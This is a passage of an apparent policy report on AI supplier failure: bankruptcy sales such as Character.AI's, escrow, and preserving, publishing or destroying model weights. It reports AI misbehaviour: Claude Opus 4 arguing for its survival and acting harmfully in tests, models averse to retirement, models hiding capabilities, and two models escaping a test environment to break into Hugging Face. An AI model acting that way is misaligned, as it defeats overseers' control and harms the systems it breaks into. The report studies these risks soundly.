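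The scheme is possible because all registries do much the same essential work, their data are already in escrow, and ICANN has the authority to change the operator. An AI version could keep a triage model running without its dashboards or planned improvements. It would need a copy of the weights, which the operator would have to arrange beforehand, spare computers able to run them, and someone with the power to order the transfer, as ICANN can. No body has that power over AI services in general.

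### Why a model is harder to move than data

Most of UKCloud's customers could run their own software on another company's machines, but the hospital cannot do that with a model it has only accessed over a network. As Wee notes, exporting data from a proprietary AI service may not preserve what the model does. The Data Act's switching right covers a customer's input and output data, along with applications and settings that the customer can use independently. Article 25, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, also lets providers withhold data about a service's internal workings if releasing it might expose trade secrets. A customer can therefore receive everything it is legally entitled to and still not have the triage model.

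How hard it is to keep a service running depends on the product. If the supplier built its service on a model with published weights, and the customer has a right to the fine-tuned version, another company can host the same model. If several cloud companies offer the same closed model, the customer may need only a new contract. The task is harder when the model exists in only one place, under one company's control.

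Any different model also needs testing before nurses can rely on it. Suppose 2% of the hospital's 240 daily patients are critically ill, or nearly five a day. If the replacement recognizes all of the first 300 such patients, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. (With no misses in n cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n.) Seeing 300 critically ill patients would take about two months, during which the hospital would have to keep the old service running or sort patients by hand.

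Exported data can shorten this wait, though they cannot recreate the old model. The hospital can match past patients' stored notes with what doctors later found and use them as test cases. It could run the replacement on 300 old critical cases in an afternoon. It would still want a short live trial, since patients and note-taking habits change. A hospital that exports its records every month and keeps a test set ready could cut the moving time t considerably, even if its supplier does nothing to help.

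### Paying for continuity without rewarding recklessness

Guaranteeing rescues could make failures more common. If lenders expect the state to keep services running, they may lend to weak companies too cheaply, and the companies may take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer warns that the AI boom looks increasingly like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for bailouts. Customers may grow careless too. The public bodies that signed late contracts with UKCloud might have checked its finances more carefully if they had expected to bear the whole cost of its failure.

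The answer is to protect the service and let the company fail. Quin ruled out a bailout for UKCloud, and the court still liquidated it. The official receiver then investigated the directors' conduct. Private lenders took the risk of Cyxtera's new loan. Letting the company fail removes much of the owners' reward for gambling, but less of the lenders'. Public money that keeps customers in place can also raise the price of the assets that lenders sell. A government can reduce that benefit by insisting on being repaid before earlier lenders get anything, but recovery is uncertain. The UK government had recovered only an eighth of its UKCloud money by May 2024, compared with about three-quarters of the £150 million it first put into liquidating Carillion, a large outsourcing company.

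It would be better for the supplier to pay in advance. The triage company could place $700,000, its expected shortfall during a four-month move, with an independent trustee who may spend it only on moving customers or closing the service. The company's lenders could not seize the money, so the trustee could lawfully spend it when needed. If raising that sum costs 10% a year, the reserve costs $70,000 annually, about 1.5% of the company's running costs. A supplier whose customers could leave in two months would need only $200,000, so suppliers would have a reason to make leaving easy. The main drawback is that the companies most likely to fail are the least able to set money aside.

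Such a reserve works best when one company fails at a time. But AI companies increasingly share lenders and data centres, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing AI infrastructure boom* warns that the borrowing behind those data centres may create new ways for financial shocks to spread. If many suppliers failed together, their customers would compete for the same replacements and engineers. The triage company's $700,000 would cover only about two-fifths of its gap if the move then took eight months instead of four.

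## Leave it to bankruptcy courts and buyers

Cyxtera's sale through a bankruptcy court kept its customers online without a government rescue like the one UKCloud received. Any AI company that fails in the United States can use the same procedure, and there is a good case that it is enough.

A bankruptcy court already has most of the powers that a special regime for AI would need. When a company files, an automatic stay stops creditors from seizing its property or collecting old debts without the court's permission. Most suppliers cannot cancel a contract merely because their customer has filed. Under DORA's recitals, European banks should write the same protection into their contracts. The judge can approve an emergency loan within days, make the company reveal who is buying it, and hear objections from anyone with a stake in the sale.

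The highest bidder will also often want to keep the service running, because a model that comes with its users is usually worth more than the model alone. A bidder risking its own money will probably study the system more closely than an official who has to write one rule for every AI company years in advance. Federal law still requires a company in Chapter 11 to manage its property according to state law, and a buyer must obey the same consumer and child-protection laws as any other operator.

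The sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with 13 million customers, shows how objections can improve a deal. The states wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before selling sensitive genetic data, which the company called impractical. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to have their data deleted. The court approved the sale, which closed on 14 July 2025. This case was easier than most because the company's founder controlled the buyer and already knew the business.

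### What a buyer can acquire

US law has no special category for model weights. Copyright protects human authorship, so it may not cover weights, which a training run produces automatically. Trade secret law fits better because it protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a laid-off engineer publishes the weights, the company can sue the engineer, but the weights are no longer secret and lose most of their value to a buyer. A bankrupt company therefore has a financial reason to guard its weights, at least until the sale.

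Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell its assets with the court's approval, after notice and a hearing. Judges generally approve a sale if the company has a sound business reason and ran a fair process. The sale can be "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes the assets without the old company's debts and creditors claim against the sale money instead. A patient harmed by the triage model before the sale would usually have to claim against the old company rather than the buyer.

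Customers with a licence have some protection. Suppose the triage supplier had licensed its fine-tuned weights to the hospital. In bankruptcy, the supplier could *reject* the licence, meaning it would stop performing the contract and leave the hospital with a claim for damages. Section 365(n), which Congress added in 1988, lets the hospital keep using the weights as they stood just before the filing for the rest of the licence, if it keeps paying royalties. If the licence or an escrow agreement promised the hospital a copy, the hospital can demand it. It has no right to updates, repairs or advice.

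Section 365(n) does little for a customer who accesses the model only over a network. That customer has bought a service and probably has no licence to the weights. Even licensees need to follow the bankruptcy case closely, because courts disagree about whether a free-and-clear sale can extinguish the rights of a licensee who fails to object.

The triage supplier itself licenses its underlying model from the developer. A bankrupt company can usually transfer its contracts to a buyer, even if the contracts forbid the transfer, as long as the buyer shows that it can perform them. Section 365(c) makes an exception where other law would let the counterparty refuse a substitute, and courts generally apply that exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. It is unclear whether it also covers licences to weights protected only as trade secrets. A careful buyer would get the developer's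 consent anyway, since without it the buyer might own a fine-tuned model that it can't legally run. In Delaware, where many large companies file for bankruptcy, a company needs consent even to keep such a licence for itself.

If a company's privacy policy told customers that it would not pass their personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy or after the court appoints a *consumer privacy ombudsman*. This independent adviser can describe the likely harm to customers and suggest less harmful terms, but cannot block the sale. The judge must refuse the sale if someone shows that it would break another law.

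### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories were investigating. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the chief executive, in a sworn statement, attributed the filing to high legal costs, a struggle to become profitable, and investors' worries about litigation. The platform still had about 12 million monthly users.

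In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell or license all or nearly all its assets free and clear. It had already found a *stalking horse*, an opening bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The bidder was Disney, which had told the company a year earlier to stop using Disney characters. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but did not want the users' data or chats.

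On 14 November, the company named an opening bidder for everything else, including the app, the models and the chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract. The buyer wanted a court order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent and free the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots. Character.AI's promises about user consent, age checks and minors lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after that.

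The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists objections from 42 attorneys general. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the data. Bidders had learned more about the company's safety failures than the court had, and the contract named no parent company or investors. The states also wanted the court to deny the bidder a $350,000 "break-up fee" if it lost the auction.

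The ombudsman was appointed late. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for one on 27 October. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the official called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot telling users that it would not share their conversations without permission. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge only encouraged the company to consider an appointment, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge later ordered one, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's justice department, describes a remit that extends beyond the statute's concern with personal data to include "AI-related assets and platform operations".

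The judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder only on condition that the company name its backer. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million, about two and a half times the cash in the opening bid. Disney won its licence for $20 million. A third company, Immersive Holdings, will buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase. According to the announcement, the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts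 or associated data, and adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. As of 5 December, the court had approved neither sale. It will hear both on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai hopes to close them around the end of the month.

This is fairly good evidence for leaving such cases to the courts. In just over seven weeks, the price rose, the buyer's backer became public, and the company excluded the children's accounts from the deal, while the platform stayed online. The company does not say why, but the states' pressure is the obvious explanation.

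The process may not work as well for a little-known company, since few bankruptcies attract 42 attorneys general. The timetable also favoured the seller. General objections were due on 18 November, six days before bids. After the auction, objectors could challenge the identity of a new winner, but if an opening bidder won, they could challenge only the conduct of the auction or changes to the contract.

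A small supplier might not survive long enough to be sold. Character.AI expects to need 80 days from filing for bankruptcy to closing a sale. To last that long, the hospital's triage supplier would need about $660,000, excluding lawyers' fees, which is more than twice its usable cash. Unless somebody lent it the rest, it would have to shut down before the sale closed.

### Models trained on data the company had no right to use

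Leaving the children's accounts out of the sale does not remove what the models may have learned from them. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, but it says it trains its models on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used children's personal disclosures to improve its model without their parents' consent, and that it hid this. The states therefore asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on that data.

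*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) sets out the argument that if Character.AI obtained users' conversations unlawfully, it also gained unlawfully from the model it built with them. Deleting the conversations does not remove that gain, and someone may still be able to extract personal details from the model. A free-and-clear sale would turn the gain into cash for creditors and give the buyer a model whose origins nobody had examined.

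The states can cite two orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. One required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy models and algorithms it had built with users' biometric information. The other, in 2022, required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any they had built with personal information from children under 13 in Kurbo's weight-loss programme. These orders show that a US regulator regards deleting a model as a realistic remedy. They are weaker as precedents because both came from settlements, so no judge had to decide whether destruction was justified, and because neither company was bankrupt. When a solvent company deletes a model, its owners bear the loss, but in a bankruptcy the loss falls on the creditors, who may include people the company has harmed.

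It would also be impractical to let an allegation alone stop a sale, because somebody disputes the training data of almost every large model. Courts could sell hardly any AI companies, and their users would lose the service. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The judge could have the ombudsman inspect those records, allow the sale of models with a lawful history, and hold back the rest until the company or the buyer had retrained them. Jones would pause the sale of the data and models until the court knows how the company built them. An inspection limited to a few weeks seems a better compromise, since a long pause could use up the money that keeps the platform online.

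If the judge holds a model back, it stays with a company that will soon have no staff, income or business.

### When nobody wants the property

A bankruptcy trustee can *abandon* property that is worthless or costs too much to keep. This takes it out of the bankruptcy and usually returns it to the failed company. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources had processed waste oil at two sites. It had more than 400,000 gallons contaminated with toxic PCBs in New Jersey and another 70,000 in New York, some of it in leaking containers. The trustee abandoned the New York site because cleanup would cost more than the site was worth, then withdrew the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system.

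The Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It called this a narrow exception that did not cover speculative future violations.

The ruling could cover dangerous weights, but only if a state had a suitable law, because it stops trustees from breaking safety laws and does not create any. A law that required companies to secure or erase models with certain dangerous abilities would probably count, but one that only required them to publish a safety plan probably would not. The state would also have to identify the hazard, because leaking oil spreads by itself, while weights do harm only if somebody obtains and runs them. A test showing that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen would be much stronger evidence than a general fear of AI.

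Cost would be less of an obstacle than it was for Quanta. Some courts have let trustees without money abandon contaminated land when the danger was not immediate, but erasing a few drives costs so much less than cleaning up oil that a trustee could rarely claim to be unable to afford it. Often the trustee would have nothing to erase, because a cloud company deletes the files of customers who stop paying. The rule would matter most for a server room in a leased building, where the landlord might sell the abandoned drives second-hand.

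The bigger problem is that *Midlantic* deals with property nobody wants, whereas dangerous weights could be a company's most valuable asset. A trustee would try to sell them. The Court's reasoning, that bankruptcy does not excuse a trustee from public-safety laws, ought to apply to a sale too, but it would help only if a law restricted who could buy the weights.

### Whether the buyer can run the model safely

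At a sale hearing, the judge considers whether the price is fair, whether the parties acted in good faith, and whether the buyer can perform the contracts it takes over. No rule requires the judge to ask whether the buyer can run the model safely. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the only employee Smirks and Pangs had to hire under its November contract was Character.AI's top lawyer. It may well hire the engineers and moderators too, and Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety standards. But the buyer will need people who can notice when a user is suicidal. It will also need a way to recognize new users who are children, since excluding the existing accounts does not stop a 14-year-old from opening another.

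A competitive auction won't reliably find such a buyer, because a bidder who plans to spend nothing on moderation can afford to pay more. The low price adds to the risk, since many investors who have never run an AI service could pay $24.7 million for the platform, or about $2 in cash for each monthly user. Licences raise a similar problem. A seller can license the same model to several buyers, each of which then has to keep the weights secure.

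When a health care business goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints a *patient care ombudsman*, who monitors the quality of care and reports at least every 60 days. The triage supplier probably would not count as a health care business, because it sells software to hospitals and does not treat the public. Congress could create a similar role for AI systems whose failure can injure people. This ombudsman would check that the buyer has enough trained staff, has seen the results of earlier safety tests, and can keep the filters working on the day of the handover.

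The rules for nuclear power are stricter, because a bankruptcy court cannot transfer a reactor's operating licence unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees that the new owner has the skills and money to run it. Requiring a similar check for every chatbot sale would be excessive, but it would be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, even if it put off some bidders and reduced what creditors received. The check would also delay the sale, and each extra two weeks would cost the triage supplier about $115,000. If no bidder passed, the court would still have to decide who should hold the weights, or whether to erase them.

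## Preserve, publish or destroy the weights

A model's weights can outlast the service that runs them. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Model deprecations*, but the company still keeps the weights.

Storing a model's weights is also far cheaper than running a service. The programmer antirez estimates that a closed frontier model takes up a few terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, five terabytes cost $100 a month to store, while the hospital's triage supplier spends $400,000 a month. A court can therefore close a service now and decide what happens to the weights later, as long as somebody pays for storage.

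It is still better for the operator to decide early. Once the operator is failing, its lenders may claim the weights, and the engineers who know where all the copies are may have left.

### Preserving the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise also covers models that Anthropic puts to significant internal use from then on. The company gives four reasons:

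- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can learn more by comparing old models with new ones.
- Some models behave dangerously when they face replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, mostly by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the test left it no other option.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative.

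Stored weights serve researchers well, but they help users only if somebody runs the model. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declines to promise the same for every model.

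Some critics think storage preserves too little. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) argues that the relationships and communities around a model dissolve while it is switched off, and that an option to bring it back is worth little if nobody ever uses it. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that many models, especially older Claude models, are averse to their own retirement, and that newer ones are less so. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers about its retirement depend partly on who asks and how, so they are weak evidence about its welfare. The safety reason for preserving weights depends only on how the model behaves, not on whether it feels anything.

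Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not settle what happens to them if the company ends. In a bankruptcy, the weights would be property for sale, and a buyer that had made no such promise could resell or delete them. This also weakens the safety reason for the promise, because it reassures a model least when the company is in trouble.

Anthropic could close this gap by naming a custodian to take over the files and paying for storage in advance. Storing a hundred models at $1,200 a year each would cost $120,000 a year. A $4 million endowment earning 3% above inflation could cover that indefinitely. Guarding the files would cost more than storing them. Tessera and Janus say that people from the organizations Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have publicly offered to help form a preservation foundation. It is uncertain whether such a foundation would outlast the companies it serves.

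### Destroying the weights

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for promising to preserve model weights, but he argues that it should not have made the promise. Safety tests are weak, he says, because a capable model may hide what it can do, and people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release. A company could therefore discover that a model already in use is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons or improve itself.

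The company would then have to shut the model down at once. Häggström imagines data centres with petrol in the sprinklers. If the company kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them elsewhere. He concludes that when the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights is reckless and the company should break its promise to preserve them. If such a case is plausible, the company should not have made the promise.

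He also rejects the safety reason for preservation. If people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, he argues, they should not have built and deployed that AI.

The risk of escape became more credible in July 2026, when, according to Brookings, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Such a break-in takes some of the skills needed to copy out several terabytes of weights. Theft may be simpler because, as antirez points out, one person with access and bad intentions is enough. A collapse increases the risk of theft, because unpaid engineers still know the passwords and the guards may have left.

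Häggström's argument is compatible with some promises to preserve weights. Anthropic could keep its commitment but add an exception for models that an independent panel finds too dangerous to store. Deciding whether to keep even one copy of such a model is harder.

A commenter on Häggström's essay suggested keeping one copy of a dangerous model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, then deleting it on a fixed date. Until then, safety researchers could study how the dangerous behaviour arose, which they couldn't do if every copy were destroyed immediately. What they learned might help them recognize the same danger in other models.

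A later deletion date increases the risk of theft. If the facility has a 1% chance each year of having the file stolen, the risk is about 2% over two years and 18% over twenty. Most of the useful research would probably come early. But researchers have to run the model to study it properly, so the facility needs powerful computers and staff, who will come and go. Someone also has to delete the file, and that may not happen if the facility's own funding has collapsed.

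Destruction works only if the operator can find and delete every copy. Amazon hosts Claude models on its own platform, for example, so Anthropic could not destroy those weights without Amazon's help. A court or regulator that orders destruction, as the FTC did with Everalbum, has the same difficulty with copies it does not know about.

### Publishing the weights

Customers can lose access to a hosted model even when the company running it is operating normally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, describes how the US government switched off Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, in June 2026. The shutdown would not have affected customers who ran an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computers.

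The best argument for publishing weights as insurance is that it reduces dependence on any single point of failure. If a developer disappears, any competent company can host its published model, and outside researchers can keep looking for faults in it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists this reduced dependence among the benefits of open weights, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

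Industry support for open weights is also partly commercial. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, prompted dozens of companies to sign a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict such models. The letter, which Microsoft published, argues that open weights assure customers they won't be locked into one provider. Fortune (2026) notes that Nvidia, one of the signers, sells the chips on which people run these models. The lock-in argument is still sound, and hospitals have as much reason as Nvidia to accept it.

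Publishing the weights protects users only partly. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so a hospital would usually still depend on a hosting company, though it could choose which one. No one can force users to install a correction, and if many products are built on the same abandoned model, they share its faults.

The main objection to publishing weights is that it can't be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual misuse, but nobody can recall the copies people already have. Users can also strip out the safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July company statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that nobody can withdraw weights after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating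 the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

A failing company is badly placed to decide whether to publish its model's weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to apply stricter limits before an open release, because developers can't correct a mistake once the weights are public. A company that has just laid off its safety team can't test whether its model meets those limits. Its creditors would also object to giving away an asset they could sell.

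It makes more sense to publish older models while the company is healthy. The safety report describes a test called *marginal risk*, the amount a release adds to the danger from models and other technology already available. The Singapore Consensus puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so a two-year-old model would usually add little risk and be worth little to creditors. An operator could publish each model a year after outsiders released something equally capable, provided the operator's own tests found nothing unusual. The safety report cautions that many small increases in risk can add up, so the operator should compare the model with what was available several years ago as well as last month.

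The hospital's triage model is a poor candidate for publication. If the supplier fine-tuned it on patients' notes, someone might be able to extract personal details from it. The developer of the underlying model would probably forbid publication too. The hospital needs a private copy that it can use.

### What to put in escrow

Escrow can provide such a copy, but the weights alone are not enough. In *What is AI escrow?*, Codekeeper, which sells the service, recommends depositing everything a qualified team would need to restore the system without its supplier. For the triage model, the deposit might contain the following.

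| Deposit | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights, with the underlying model if they need it | A partial set of weights may not run |
| Serving code and the exact versions of other software | A newer version may fail or change the results |
| Settings and written instructions to the model | The same weights can behave differently under other instructions |
| Connections to the hospital's records | The model has to receive each patient's notes |
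| Test cases with the answers the live service gave | Staff can check that the restored model behaves the same way |
| Setup guide and hardware requirements | The supplier's engineers will not be there to help |

The biggest obstacle is often that the underlying model belongs to another company. If the triage supplier can only use that model over a network, it has no base weights to deposit, and its own additions may be useless without them. The model's developer would then have to join the escrow agreement or promise to serve the hospital directly.

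Deposits also go out of date. Codekeeper advises updating them automatically every day. Escode, another escrow company, keeps a list of the outside software the product depends on. Passwords need particular care, because a login to the supplier's cloud account is useless once the cloud company closes the account.

Codekeeper sells three levels of checking. The cheapest confirms that the files are present and undamaged. The next also tracks changes to the model over time. At the most expensive level, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment. Codekeeper profits from selling this last check, but it is the only one an emergency department should rely on, because complete, undamaged files can still fail to run. The hospital should repeat the rebuild after any major change, on the type of computer it would use in an emergency.

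### When to release the deposit

Bankruptcy and the end of operations are the standard conditions for releasing a deposit. Codekeeper suggests adding others, such as a steep price rise or the withdrawal of a particular model version. The customer gets the right to use the deposit for its own system but does not own the deposit.

The .wed domain shows how a poorly chosen condition for emergency intervention can cause trouble. An emergency operator may step in when a registry exceeds a set amount of downtime in any of its five critical functions (ICANN, 2017). The registry behind .wed had a business problem, but its technical systems still worked. Domain Incite reported, from several sources, that someone switched off the public directory of domain owners, with ICANN's knowledge, so that the emergency rules would apply. They chose the directory because losing it would do the least harm.

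An AI escrow agreement should therefore include financial events that an outsider can confirm, such as an unpaid cloud bill or two missed deposits. It should also specify what happens after the emergency. ICANN (2021) reports that it did not end the failed .wed registry's contract until October 2020, nearly three years after the emergency began. Owners could not renew their .wed addresses while the emergency operator was in charge.

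Release also has to be fast enough. Codekeeper notifies the supplier and allows time for a dispute before delivery. Suppose the hospital needs two days to establish that its supplier has gone, the agreement allows seven days for disputes, and installation takes three. The model would be back on day 12, but the nurses can manage without it for only ten days. With a two-day dispute period, it would be back on day 7.

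The hospital could save more time by installing an encrypted copy in advance. The escrow agent would then hold only the key, which it could send in seconds. The hospital would need to test the copy regularly, and the agent would unlock it for each test.

Special hardware can limit what the hospital does with an unlocked model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a system that releases the key only after a machine has proved that it is running approved software. The weights are then readable only inside a protected part of that machine, so the hospital could use the model but not copy it. The *Confidential Inference Paper* covers the same kind of protection but not insecure backups, which a custodian would have to secure separately. The body that releases the keys must also be independent of the supplier, because otherwise the supplier's collapse would lock the hospital out.

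### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the only key to the encrypted weights can lose it, sell it or go out of business. The operator can instead share the key, like the power to renew a permit, among different kinds of organizations, such as a university, a bank and a hospital association. The encrypted weights can then be stored in several places, since nobody can read them without the key.

One method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The operator picks a random curve of the form 7 + ax + bx², such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives each holder a different point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the curve's values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42.

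Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate its value at x = 0, which is the key. The first three would calculate 3×10 − 3×15 + 22 = 7. For every possible key, there is a curve that passes through any two of the points, so two holders cannot tell which key is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the size of the key.

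This method requires somebody to reassemble the key, and that person could steal it then. *Threshold encryption* avoids this by letting each holder do part of the decryption separately. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) define it as encryption that any t of k parties can jointly undo, while t − 1 of them learn nothing about the contents.

Requiring every key holder to take part is dangerous. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his part. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association had to cancel the election and planned to rerun it so that any two of the three trustees could count the votes. The new rule protects against one lost part, but it lets two trustees collude, which the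 original design was meant to prevent. If the association had required any three of five trustees, it could have lost two parts and still stopped any two trustees from colluding.

### Choosing how many holders must agree

Suppose each holder has an independent 20% chance of losing its share or disappearing over the life of a deposit. If recovering the weights takes three of five shares, they are lost when at least three holders fail. The chance is 5.12% for exactly three failures, 0.64% for four and 0.03% for five, or about 5.8% in total.

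Suppose also that a thief has a 5% chance of compromising each holder. The thief needs at least three shares and has about a 0.12% chance of getting them. Other arrangements compare as follows.

| Holders needed | Chance of losing the weights | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.12% |
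| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.00003% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 0.02% |

With five holders, a higher threshold makes theft less likely and loss more likely. On these figures, a threshold of two is best if theft and loss would be about equally bad. Three becomes better once theft is 2.4 times as bad as loss, and four once it is about 180 times as bad.

For an extremely dangerous model, even requiring four of five holders to unlock the weights may not be enough. When researchers unlock the weights to study them, a thief may be able to copy the file without any of the shares. If that adds a one in 1,000 chance of theft, destroying the weights is better than any five-holder arrangement once theft is about 700 times as bad as loss. A triage model would fall far below that ratio, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily exceed it, so Häggström is right about the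 pandemic model unless the research could prevent a comparable disaster.

Adding holders can reduce both risks, as moving from three of five to four of seven does, but only if the holders fail independently. If they all depend on the same donor, and there is a 3% chance that the donor's money runs out and they all close, a three-of-five scheme has an 8.6% chance of losing the weights. Adding more holders who depend on that donor could not bring the risk below 3%. A group of holders in different countries, with different sources of money, is better than a larger group of similar ones.

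Regular checks help even more. Suppose the 20% chance of failure is spread evenly over ten years. If the holders test their shares every year, the remaining holders can replace anyone who has failed and issue a new set of shares. The weights are then lost only if three holders fail in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls from 5.8% to about 0.1%. The association's trustees might have found the missing key in time if they had run such a test before voting closed.

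A split key also makes a deletion date easier to enforce. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, destroying three makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, though it does not affect copies that somebody has already unlocked and kept. Each holder could agree to destroy its share on the chosen date without waiting for an order. If each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, there is a 99.1% chance that at least three will, even if the operator disappeared years earlier.

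## Let agents carry on after their operator is gone

Keeping model weights safe for decades takes regular work, which an agent could do long after its operator is gone. This is one of several jobs that arguably should not end when the person running the agent dies or the organization dissolves.

Care is another reason to let agents carry on. Suppose a woman's agent pays her disabled son's rent, orders his medicines and books his carers. He will need it most after she dies, but an expiring permit would then run out because nobody would be there to renew it. On a smaller scale, the hospital's patients who need a check-up after surgery still need one after the booking agent's company has folded.

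The law already lets people direct what happens after their death through wills, trusts and foundations. These all depend on living people, who grow old, lose interest and charge fees. If a professional trustee costs $2,000 a year, nobody will hire one to send $50 a month to a retired neighbour, but an agent might do it for very little. This argument for letting agents carry on is based on the needs of the neighbour and the son, so it holds whether or not models have interests of their own.

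Two speculative designs from August 2026 describe what such agents would require. Both put the agent on a blockchain, a record that thousands of independent computers keep jointly, so no single company can alter it or switch it off. The agent buys computing time with its own digital money.

### An agent that carries out a will

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) begins with a will that governs a person's agent after they die. While the person is alive, an automated interviewer asks them what the agent may say, spend and refuse, how long it should run and who may end it. The person can revise their answers and rehearse how the agent would deal with a grieving relative or an impostor. After the person dies, the will can't be changed. The agent may switch to a newer model and keep adding to its memory, but it must still follow the original will.

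The agent starts work only after a proof of death, which outsiders can contest. Anyone who puts down a deposit may claim that the person has died. Evidence then accumulates from official registers, witnesses named in the will, and the person's own silence, which counts for more the longer it lasts. Stronger evidence shortens the period for objections. If there is a single authenticated sign of life, the claim fails and the claimant loses the deposit.

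Mistakes are more serious here than with an expiring permit, because an owner's silence helps to start an agent rather than stop one. Hu and Long concede that the procedure will eventually declare some missing people dead while they are still alive, and that money payable on a death puts a price on somebody's life.

Companies avoid the second problem, and a public register usually records their dissolution. But a company can stop functioning months before it legally ends, as the hospital's supplier did. A company's will would have to take effect after an earlier event that is easy to check, such as an unpaid cloud bill.

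The owner's money passes to the agent as an endowment, and the agent may spend only what the endowment earns. An agent that costs $3,600 a year needs an endowment of $120,000 if the return is 3%. In a year when the return is 1%, the agent has only $1,200 and must cut back. The protocol sets out four levels of activity: full operation, memorial duties only, a bare "archival heartbeat", and dormancy.

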